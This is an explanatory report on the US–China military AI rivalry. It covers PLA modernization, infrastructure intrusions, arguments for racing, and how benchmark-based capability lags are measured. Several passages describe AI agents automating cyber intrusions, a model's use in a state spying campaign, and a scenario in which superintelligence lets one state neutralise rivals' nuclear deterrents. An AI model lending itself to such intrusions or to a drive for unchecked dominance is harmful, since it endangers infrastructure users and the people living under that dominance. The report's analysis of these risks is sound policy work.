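# Military AI as a race with China: the case for matching Chinese capabilities and the role of cyberattacks on infrastructure

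## Background: military AI, the two rivals and the kinds of cyber intrusion

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as sorting satellite images, steering drones and breaking into computer networks. The United States and China have the world's two strongest AI industries, and each plans its forces with the other in mind. Many American officials, officers and technology executives say the two countries are in a military AI race and argue that the United States must match or outpace China. They often point to the Chinese hackers whom US agencies have found inside American power, water, telephone and government systems. People on both sides of that argument use some of its main terms loosely, especially "race" and "attack", so it helps to define them first.

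### What armed forces use AI for

A good deal of military AI does office work such as data analysis. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on more than 9,000 public requests in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, invited companies to bid on AI-related projects in 2023 and 2024. Some of the requests were for software that would comb through news, social media and business data to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Such software can process more material than any staff of analysts could read, and people decide what to do about the results.

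A decision-support system also proposes options to a commander. If a headquarters has a drone video, a radar track and an intercepted radio call, the software can work out that all three come from the same vehicle, mark it on a map and suggest which unit could strike it. The US Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta are such systems. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was trying to buy its own, partly because it hopes software can make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

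Autonomous vehicles steer or follow targets partly on their own. A drone with a small onboard image-recognition program can keep following a truck after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. Coordinating many such machines is a separate problem. One Chinese request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

AI can write the code for cyberattacks. US agencies warned in August 2026 that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers made by Siemens, as Starks (2026) reported in *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors*. The agencies did not name the hackers, so the case is not evidence of what any particular army does, but it does show a method that both armies and criminals can use.

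*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is a study for the research organization RAND of more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals. It found that PLA authors write most about the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and about using AI to speed it up. They also often write about supply, transport and maintenance. The RAND researchers caution that journal articles may be a poor guide to what units do.

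### Frontier models and the AI inside weapons

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train frontier models with enormous amounts of compute (processing power, mostly from specialized chips) and usually run them in data centers. A single model can summarize a report, translate an intercepted message and write software. It can also serve as an AI agent, planning a series of actions and carrying them out with software tools.

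Most of the AI in weapons is much narrower. The program that guides a drone toward a truck may only pick out vehicles in a video feed, and it has to run on a chip light enough to fly. Its quality depends on the right training images, a good camera and plenty of field testing. Having the best chatbot doesn't guarantee any of these, so a country could lead in frontier models and still trail in drones.

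The overlap is growing, though. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes one project to bring AI agents into battle management and another to spread AI tools across the department's workforce, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*. Some Chinese requests likewise mention "large foundation models". Any army can also use an open-weight model without asking its developer, because anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters.

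### Arms races, and three aims that people confuse

In an arms race, rival states build up their forces in response to one another. Two countries that each modernize for their own reasons are not in an arms race, even if they arm at the same time. The practical test is whether one would slow down if the other did. An arms race also has no finish line, though American officials often speak as if AI had one. President Trump, for example, declared in the November order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI.

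Calls to "win" or "compete" can stand for any of three aims:

- Matching a rival means having forces about as capable as the rival's. It makes sense as a goal only where the rival has something one lacks. In overall military power it is China that has set itself this task, since the PLA's long-term goal is to equal or surpass the US military by the middle of the century.
- Staying ahead means keeping a lead, however good or bad the rival is. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register, Trump linked US leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". This aim has no natural stopping point, because every advance by the rival is a reason for another of one's own.
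- Denying a rival technology means keeping it out of the rival's hands. US export controls on advanced chips are the main example. Denial adds nothing to one's own forces, and it can fail even when those forces are excellent.

A government can pursue all three at once, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a report that the PLA wants American chips supports denial, but it does not show that the PLA has any weapon the United States needs to match.

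A country can also counter a weapon without building its own version. If China builds AI that finds submarines, the useful American response may be quieter submarines and better decoys rather than a copy of the Chinese system. Probasco and colleagues recommend counter-sensing, deception and resilience in response to China's sensing programs.

The word "deny" has a second use that can mislead. In the preface to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War's annual report to Congress, officials write that they seek only to deny any country the ability to dominate the United States or its allies in the Indo-Pacific. There they mean preventing an outcome, by having strong forces in the region, and not withholding technology. (The Department of War is the Defense Department. It has used the new name as a secondary title since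 an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.)

### How the PLA describes its own modernization

In 2020 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the commission that commands the PLA, summed up the modernization of the armed forces as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wang and colleagues explain these as stages that build on one another. Mechanization means acquiring modern ships, aircraft, vehicles and missiles that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means connecting this equipment so that it produces digital data that commanders can share. The result is far more data than people can handle, and intelligentization means using AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

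The stages overlap in practice. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA is working on informatization and intelligentization at the same time. Incomplete informatization holds back intelligentization, because an army with patchy networks has little data for its AI. Some PLA writers have high hopes for intelligentization. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology, has written of the goal of opening a new "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

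Much of the technology has to come from outside the traditional arms industry because China's state defense conglomerates have struggled to develop it. China therefore draws civilian companies and universities into military development, a policy called military-civil fusion. The state steers research toward uses that serve both civilian and military markets and lowers the barriers that keep newcomers out of defense contracts. In July 2024 the party leadership adopted further reforms meant to speed this up. The PLA's purchase requests illustrate the policy, since they are published openly and aimed largely at firms that have never worked for the military. Most offer small budgets and set deadlines of three to six months, which suit prototypes better than major weapons.

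Contract records suggest that fusion is less complete than American commentators sometimes assume when they treat every Chinese technology company as an arm of the PLA. A Georgetown study of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, cited by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, found that state-owned enterprises and defense-linked institutes still formed the core of the supplier base and that many newer vendors made up the rest. The Pentagon also buys AI from commercial firms, but the Chinese state directs more of the arrangement.

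### Spying, prepositioning and disruption

News reports call almost any computer break-in a "cyberattack", whatever the intruder's purpose. Spies break in to copy information, such as emails, weapon designs and call records, and they want the system to keep working so that they can keep collecting. Governments on all sides do this, and few treat it as an act of war.

Prepositioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so that the intruder can disrupt it later. The intruder may steal almost nothing. A small water utility holds few secrets that a foreign government would want, so investigators suspect prepositioning when a state's hackers stay inside one for months.

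Disruption means using access to a computer system to stop or damage something. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government later tied to Russian military intelligence opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut electricity to roughly 225,000 customers for several hours.

The early steps of all three kinds of intrusion look much alike to the defender. An intruder who copies a substation's wiring plan may be collecting intelligence, preparing sabotage or doing both, and the defender has to infer the purpose from the choice of target and from what the intruder leaves alone. Official language also blurs the distinction. The Department of War's 2025 report lists Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, under "cyberespionage campaigns", and in the same sentence describes capabilities that could disrupt the US military in a conflict.

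### Office networks and operational technology

The harm an intruder can do also depends on which computers they have reached. A utility has an office network for email, billing and personnel files, like any other business. It also has operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. One common type is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that might read a sensor in a water tank and switch a pump on or off. An intruder who disables these controllers can stop the water supply, which is more serious than the expense and embarrassment of losing the office network.

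Careful operators separate office networks from control systems, but seldom completely, because engineers and suppliers need remote access to the plant, and intruders can use that access too. *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (Monitum OT, 2026), a bulletin for industrial security staff, describes break-ins that typically start in office systems or internet-facing devices and can reach the remote-access links into the plant. The hackers in Ukraine took this route, first emailing office staff, then stealing passwords and logging in to the control systems as if they were employees.

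Hackers can sometimes reach control systems without first going through a company's business network. Those described in the August 2026 warning used internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers that were connected directly to the internet and had old software or weak protection. Siemens replied that the warning contained no new flaws in its products, only new ways of exploiting bad configurations. The agencies said the attacks could disrupt industrial processes or cause safety incidents. The seriousness of an intrusion at a power company therefore depends largely on whether the intruder reached the business network or the control systems.

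### A short chronology

- In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan with the goal of making the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030.
- In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, concluded that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era.
- In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
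- In May 2023 Microsoft and the US government, together with allied agencies, published the first public reports on Volt Typhoon.
- In July 2025 President Trump released his AI Action Plan, which called for removing regulations that hold back American AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- In January 2026 the Pentagon issued its AI strategy, with the aim of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force.
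- In autumn 2026 hackers ran campaigns against infrastructure, government and police organizations worldwide with AI agents that automate much of an intrusion, as the FBI announced in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026).

### Why US agencies now write "Super Intelligence"

The title of that FBI announcement could alarm a reader who does not know that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump imposed the requirement in an executive order he signed on September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The order gave the president's science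 adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

For now the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which is broad enough to include a spam filter. AI researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, as distinct from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal people at most mental work.

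When the FBI writes of "SI-enabled" attacks, it means attacks with the help of AI, as Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Agencies apply the rule unevenly. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, uses both terms, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching federal documents from after September 2026 needs to look for both terms.

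## The argument that the United States must match China

People who say the United States must match China usually give only part of their reasoning, such as a remark about Chinese drones or a warning about hackers. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will largely decide which armed forces have the advantage.
2. China is seeking that advantage.
3. China could reach or pass the American level.
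4. Falling behind China would be dangerous and hard to reverse.

Conclusion: the United States must therefore match or outpace China.

### Why supporters believe the premises

Supporters expect AI to matter in nearly every part of a war. At a December 2025 panel included in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, listed three changes in warfare: more powerful cyber and information operations, cheap drones, and precise strikes that get through defenses. He said AI dominates all three because the side that makes the best use of data, compute and algorithms will do best in each. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

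Supporters point mostly to official goals as evidence of China's intentions. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. China's 2017 national AI plan has the same target date.

The Pentagon's main spokesman on whether China could catch up is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He told the December panel that the United States was ahead, with the four leading AI companies and the most advanced chips, but he gave several reasons why the lead might not last. Chinese companies build models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of stronger American ones. The Chinese government can order the whole country to pursue a priority, and it can combine data sets faster than the United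 States can. Huawei is developing its own AI chips, and China has more people to put on AI research.

Michael was talking about the AI industry in general. The lead in military AI is less certain. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in The Star's *The AI race* that she doesn't "think anyone is really confident" of that lead, but she added that the Pentagon believes it is ahead in military technology overall.

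The premise that China could catch up is hard to refute because it is only a claim about what is possible. A large American lead today doesn't disprove it, since supporters can reply that the lead exists only because the United States has been racing. But the premise also supports a weaker conclusion than the claim that China probably will catch up.

The last premise is that falling behind would be hard to reverse because military programs take a long time. Gary Roughead, who headed the US Navy from 2007 to 2011, warned in a 2024 column for Air Force Times that delays to new American fighters would put US control of the air at risk by 2035. "In warfare, there is no second place," he wrote. Michael (2026) likewise argued in *Science and Technology Posture*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, that American security depends on outpacing adversaries.

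The argument works only if all four premises are true. If a reader gave each an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. Supporters can answer that countries prepare even for wars they think unlikely, and that a 41 percent chance of dangerous inferiority would justify a good deal of spending.

### The missing premise

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if racing would avert the danger and nothing else would do so as well or more cheaply.

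Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, defend part of this assumption by arguing that no treaty could do the job. They expect China to sign one and cheat, while the American legal system held American companies to the rules. They also say that because China is behind, a general slowdown would help it. Inspectors, moreover, would have little to inspect. They could count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that contains this last point, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose.)

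Officials often use the phrase "unilateral disarmament" to summarize this reasoning. The Pentagon's top AI officer used it in September 2026 to reject calls for a slowdown, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The phrase only describes a proposal that the United States stop while China continues, so to reject a proposal that both stop, supporters must also argue that China would cheat. Some critics, including Rendall and colleagues, object that a race would create its own dangers.

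### Michael's statement of August 2026

In August 2026 Michael spoke about the race again, in an interview at an AI event held by the news site Breitbart in Washington. Russian state media presented the interview as a Pentagon admission. RIA Novosti (2026) headlined its report *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* ("China could overtake the US in the technological race over AI, the Pentagon has said"). Aleshin (2026) gave the same account in *В Пентагоне признали, что Китай может обогнать США в технологической гонке*, published on the state broadcaster's site Vesti.

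The quotation from Michael that Aleshin attributes to the Pentagon's website is more measured than either headline. In a rough translation back into English, Michael said that if the United States does not lead in this field, its military and economic superiority will be at risk and the twenty-first century will turn out differently. He added that the outcome could affect whether the American or the Chinese model of development prevails.

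Michael's August statement is a claim about what would happen if the United States lost its lead. He gave no estimate of how likely that is, and the quotation contains no new evidence of Chinese progress. His position had hardly changed since December, when he said the United States was ahead but China could catch up. In May he also warned senators about the consequences of losing technological dominance, according to the War Department. Michael runs the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI and has called it his top priority, so he has a reason to stress the danger. His August statement should not be cited as a Pentagon finding that China is about to pull ahead.

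### Faster decisions in a war over Taiwan

Supporters worry about different things, and they need different evidence for each. Military officers tend to think first about a war in the western Pacific, most likely over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims.

In such a war, each side would search a huge area of sea and sky for the other's ships, aircraft and missile launchers. The side that found its targets first could strike first. Paparo wants AI to provide "decision superiority", the ability to understand a situation, decide and act better than the enemy. He also wants AI to blind and deceive the enemy's sensors so that enemy weapons miss.

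The larger purpose is to deter a rival from attacking. GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* quotes Paparo as saying that adversaries must know "the cost of aggression far outweighs any benefit". He wants large numbers of autonomous drones so that a rival would lose too much to attempt an assault on the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. He was confident that the United States would win a war, but concerned about how many people and how much equipment and time it would lose.

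Officials were worried about American readiness before Paparo took command, at least as early as 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported its findings. In its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that grew out of the commission, later urged the president to seize the "commanding ground" in AI warfare.

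Roughead reached a similar conclusion in a column about fighter aircraft and budgets, without appealing to decision speed. He wanted Congress to fund two new AI-powered fighters, one for the Navy and one for the Air Force, after the Navy had delayed $1 billion of spending on its version. He also noted that China was building 100 J-20 fighters a year, while the US Air Force was getting only 60 to 70 new F-35s. Most of his figures concern ships and aircraft, and would be just as worrying if neither country had AI.

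Other supporters say the speed of adoption matters most. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the Pentagon released its AI strategy in January 2026, according to the War Department. A month earlier he had complained that Pentagon staff used AI far less than the general population. Plumb, a former Pentagon chief digital and AI officer, and Horowitz also expect adoption to decide the military AI race (*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, 2025). An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief says that once both sides have good enough models, a three-month lead can disappear if the other side is better at putting them to use.

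The Taiwan case depends most on premise 1, that AI will decide military advantage. It would fail if realistic exercises or wars showed that better AI made little difference to who won. That could happen if something other than decision speed limited both sides. A commander who gets a target in ten seconds instead of ten minutes gains little if the nearest missile is out of range or the force has run out of missiles. The deterrence part would also fail if Chinese leaders based their decisions about Taiwan on politics and paid little attention to who had the better AI.

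Paparo's remarks also raise doubt about whether matching China is the right goal. He said that an attacker traditionally needs about three times the defender's strength, and that when both sides have drones the ratio could rise to twenty or even a hundred to one. If so, drones help the defender even when the attacker has them too. The United States and its partners would then need only enough drones to stop an invasion, which may be far fewer than China has.

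### Lasting dominance for the first country to reach AGI

A more dramatic form of the argument is that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain a permanent lead over its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay "The free world must prevail".

Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project was the crash program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The comparison implies that the government would direct work toward a single goal and that a rival might reach it first.

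The reasoning runs in steps:

- AGI could do the work of AI researchers. A company or government could run a great many copies of it at once, so research would speed up.
- Faster research would produce better AI, which would do still faster research. Before long the leading country might have superintelligence.
- That country could turn its superintelligence to weapons. It might locate a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that nothing gets through.
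- The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter anyone, and the rival would have little power to resist.

Small leads become important if AI greatly speeds up research. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a country one year ahead would lead by about ten years of progress at the old rate. In 2026, a one-year gap in weapons would barely matter, but a ten-year gap would be very large.

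This form of the argument depends most on premise 4, especially the claim that falling behind would be hard to reverse. Several objections, if correct, would undermine the argument. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Other scholars expect spies to steal the leader's methods before the advantage becomes decisive. The leader would also have to procure and manufacture new designs, which might take long enough for others to catch up. The case for lasting dominance would also be weak if several developers reached each new level of AI within months of one another and none pulled steadily further ahead.

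The argument also depends on China aiming for AGI, or at least being likely to reach it, which is disputed. In testimony for the House committee hearing *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution said that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), there has also been little careful study of how AGI would affect the rivalry.

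Some people who want the United States to win the military contest would rather keep AGI out of it. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguishes the ordinary competition in AI from the race to AGI and says that "conflating these races invites catastrophe". He wants the United States to dominate the first without setting off a disaster in the second. On this view, evidence that the Army needs better targeting software does not justify a Manhattan Project for AGI.

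### Whose political values the technology spreads

Other supporters care more about which government's values AI will spread around the world than about who would win a war. In June 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead.

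Dodge and Hochberg give the fullest reasons for matching China. They argue that the US and Chinese governments want incompatible world orders, and that whichever country leads in AI will have more power to shape the order it prefers. As an example, they cite the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China's premier proposed in July 2025. They see it as a way for Beijing to set the rules while sounding cooperative.

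Influence could also spread through ordinary business. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. China is a serious competitor here. Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the defense contractor Booz Allen, told the December panel that developers had built more new models on top of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on any other model in the world. Some of those developers were in Silicon Valley, and he said they chose Qwen because it was cheap. A company that builds on Qwen starts from choices that Alibaba made under Chinese law, including how to handle political questions.

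The administration doesn't always describe the rivalry as a clash of values. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the AI Action Plan mentions China only twice and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy refers to a "decent peace" that China could also accept.

The values case needs a demanding form of premise 2. Besides a strong army and a modern economy, China would have to want to change how other countries govern themselves or deal with one another, and to see AI as a means of doing so. Evidence that Chinese leaders mainly want growth and control at home would refute this premise, as would evidence that countries using Chinese models keep their laws and politics largely unchanged, perhaps because their own developers retrain the models to suit local needs.

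Even if the values case is right, it supports a different policy from the one military officers want. A start-up in Jakarta might switch from Qwen to a cheaper American open-weight model, but a better American drone swarm would not persuade it to.

### AI to defend networks against AI

The last form of the argument is about computer networks and draws most on the reports of Chinese hackers. All large software systems contain flaws, and AI can now find many of them faster than people can. A hacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Supporters conclude that defenders need AI at least as good as the attackers' to find and fix the flaws first.

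Rozanski predicted in December 2025 that within a year AI agents would be attacking networks with essentially no human involvement. He said defenses would also have to run on AI because people cannot act that fast. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in military technology companies, told the same panel that he had friends who could use the latest tools to "break into almost anything". Michael said that unless the United States changed how it defended itself and punished attackers, Americans would be "sitting ducks". All three have a professional interest in more government work on AI, and Rozanski and Lonsdale also have a financial one. They may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want other evidence.

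Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, defended their access to Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, despite a government ban on the company's products. They argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to discover and fix flaws in the Pentagon's own systems, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, so the agency wanted it for attack as well as defense.

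In a July 2026 talk for the Lexington Institute (2026), Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, said that adversaries were prepositioning disruptive capabilities deep in sensitive American networks and that AI was magnifying the problem. As part of the remedy, she proposed bringing AI into every function of the department. She also wanted engineers to build security and resilience into technology from the start, which would help against any intruder, with or without AI.

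Supporters of this view accept, as part of premise 1, that only equal or better AI can stop an attacker's AI. Dodge and Hochberg say, in the section that Claude largely wrote, that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one." Tests could show that this is false. Defenders might stop most AI-assisted intrusions with ordinary measures, such as installing updates and keeping control systems off the internet. They might also do well with a weaker model than the attacker's, because they can examine their own code and networks from the inside.

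It is also unclear why China's models should be the standard. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used an American model, Claude, in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Defenders have to cope with the best AI that attackers can get, whichever country built it, so American utilities would face that problem even if China had no AI companies.

### The questions a judge must answer

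The questions below cover capabilities and aims first, then the intrusions, and then policy, because someone who starts with policy is likely to assume the answers to the other questions.

1. How far do the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and is the gap growing or shrinking?
2. Could China overtake the United States, given its chips, electricity, researchers and money?
3. What AI have the two armed forces actually put to use, and has it changed how well they fight?
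4. What is China trying to achieve with AI, and does it include AGI, control of Taiwan or a different world order?
5. What did the Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure do, which computers did they reach, and how certain is it that they worked for the Chinese state?
6. How much did AI add to what hackers could already do?
7. Would better American AI have prevented those intrusions, or would other measures have worked as well?
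8. Would matching or outpacing China make the United States safer than the alternatives, once the risks of racing are part of the comparison?

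## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

During 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones ranged from about six weeks to about eight months. The estimates differ mainly because testers chose different benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and partly because they counted time differently. Depending on which estimates someone quotes, China can look almost level or the American lead can look safe. Knowing how the estimates were made therefore helps in judging whether China could reach or pass the American level.

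### How to calculate a lag

A capability lag is the time between American models first reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model reaching it. Testers measure it by scoring many models on a common scale, finding the first American model that scored at least as well as a given Chinese model, and counting the months between the two releases.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. CAISI (2026) therefore put the lag at about eight months.

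Measuring the lag between Chinese and American models is rarely simple, because companies release models weeks or months apart and two models almost never get exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On one index, K3 scored between an American model from early February and a stronger one from early March. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the February model and 4.4 months counting from the March model. Measuring the distance between trend lines drawn through each country's best models gave 6.1 months.

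The measured lag also depends on how statistical uncertainty is handled. Epoch AI, a research group, compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. It reran its analysis many times on randomly resampled scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the reruns. This gave an average lag of four months. The lag would have been six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

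All these lags are backward-looking, measuring how long Chinese models took to match earlier American ones. A government planning for a race would rather have a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. That is about twice the backward-looking lag.

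### Item response theory

Averaging test scores is a poor way to put models on a common scale. Models from different years have usually taken different tests, and 60 percent on a hard test is better than 60 percent on an easy one. Testers therefore borrow a method from school examinations, called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its basic formula is:

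P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P(correct) is the probability that the model answers the question correctly.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the model has a 50 percent chance.
- a is the slope. It sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, so a question with a high a is good at separating models of similar ability.
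- exp is the exponential function: exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

When *a* = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73 percent chance of solving it. The chance is 88 percent at two units above and 27 percent at one unit below.

A computer estimates every ability θ and difficulty b from a large table of which models solved which questions, adjusting the values until the predicted probabilities fit the table as closely as possible. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so models that never took the same test can be compared fairly. Only the difference between θ and b affects the prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

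CAISI uses the simplest version, in which a is the same for every question. Epoch AI makes its comparisons with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a separate difficulty and slope for each benchmark. CAISI converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. It gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

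The method's main weakness is that it rates each model's overall ability with a single score. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved and includes Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as a second American model.

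| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
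| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

In mathematics and science, DeepSeek did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. The mathematics tests are a poor measure of which model is ahead, because all three models nearly always solve their advanced high-school problems. The large differences are in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles; PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

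The overall lag therefore depends on how much weight each domain gets. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so the single hacking benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. CAISI also ran DeepSeek on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the full score from that part. Someone who cared mainly about science could fairly report a shorter lag from the same table.

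DeepSeek's own technical report would put the lag at about two months, which is very different from CAISI's estimate. It shows V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on benchmarks the company selected. CAISI's margin of error is small compared with the difference between the two estimates. It was plus or minus 28 points, or only about half a month either way, since the American frontier had been rising by more than 50 points a month.

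### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Two of the nine benchmarks are not public. CAISI built PortBench itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the relevant ARC-AGI-2 questions off the internet. Outsiders can't check whether these two tests are fair, and both are among the three on which DeepSeek did worst. But keeping the questions secret also prevents developers from training a model on them. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly.

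Another objection is that the US government is testing its rivals' products. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, and it announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek models under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks". CAISI also chooses what to publish. In late 2025 it measured how closely Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed Communist Party talking points, but its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and that model's successors contain no such test. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that results on the manipulation of models' outputs were no longer being published (Khanna 2026).

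CAISI's later findings make deliberate exaggeration less likely. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* rated that Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the lag was about six months, two months shorter than DeepSeek's. On hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same match on AISI's own set of 70 hacking tasks. AISI is not neutral, since Britain is an American ally, but its team and tests are separate from CAISI's.

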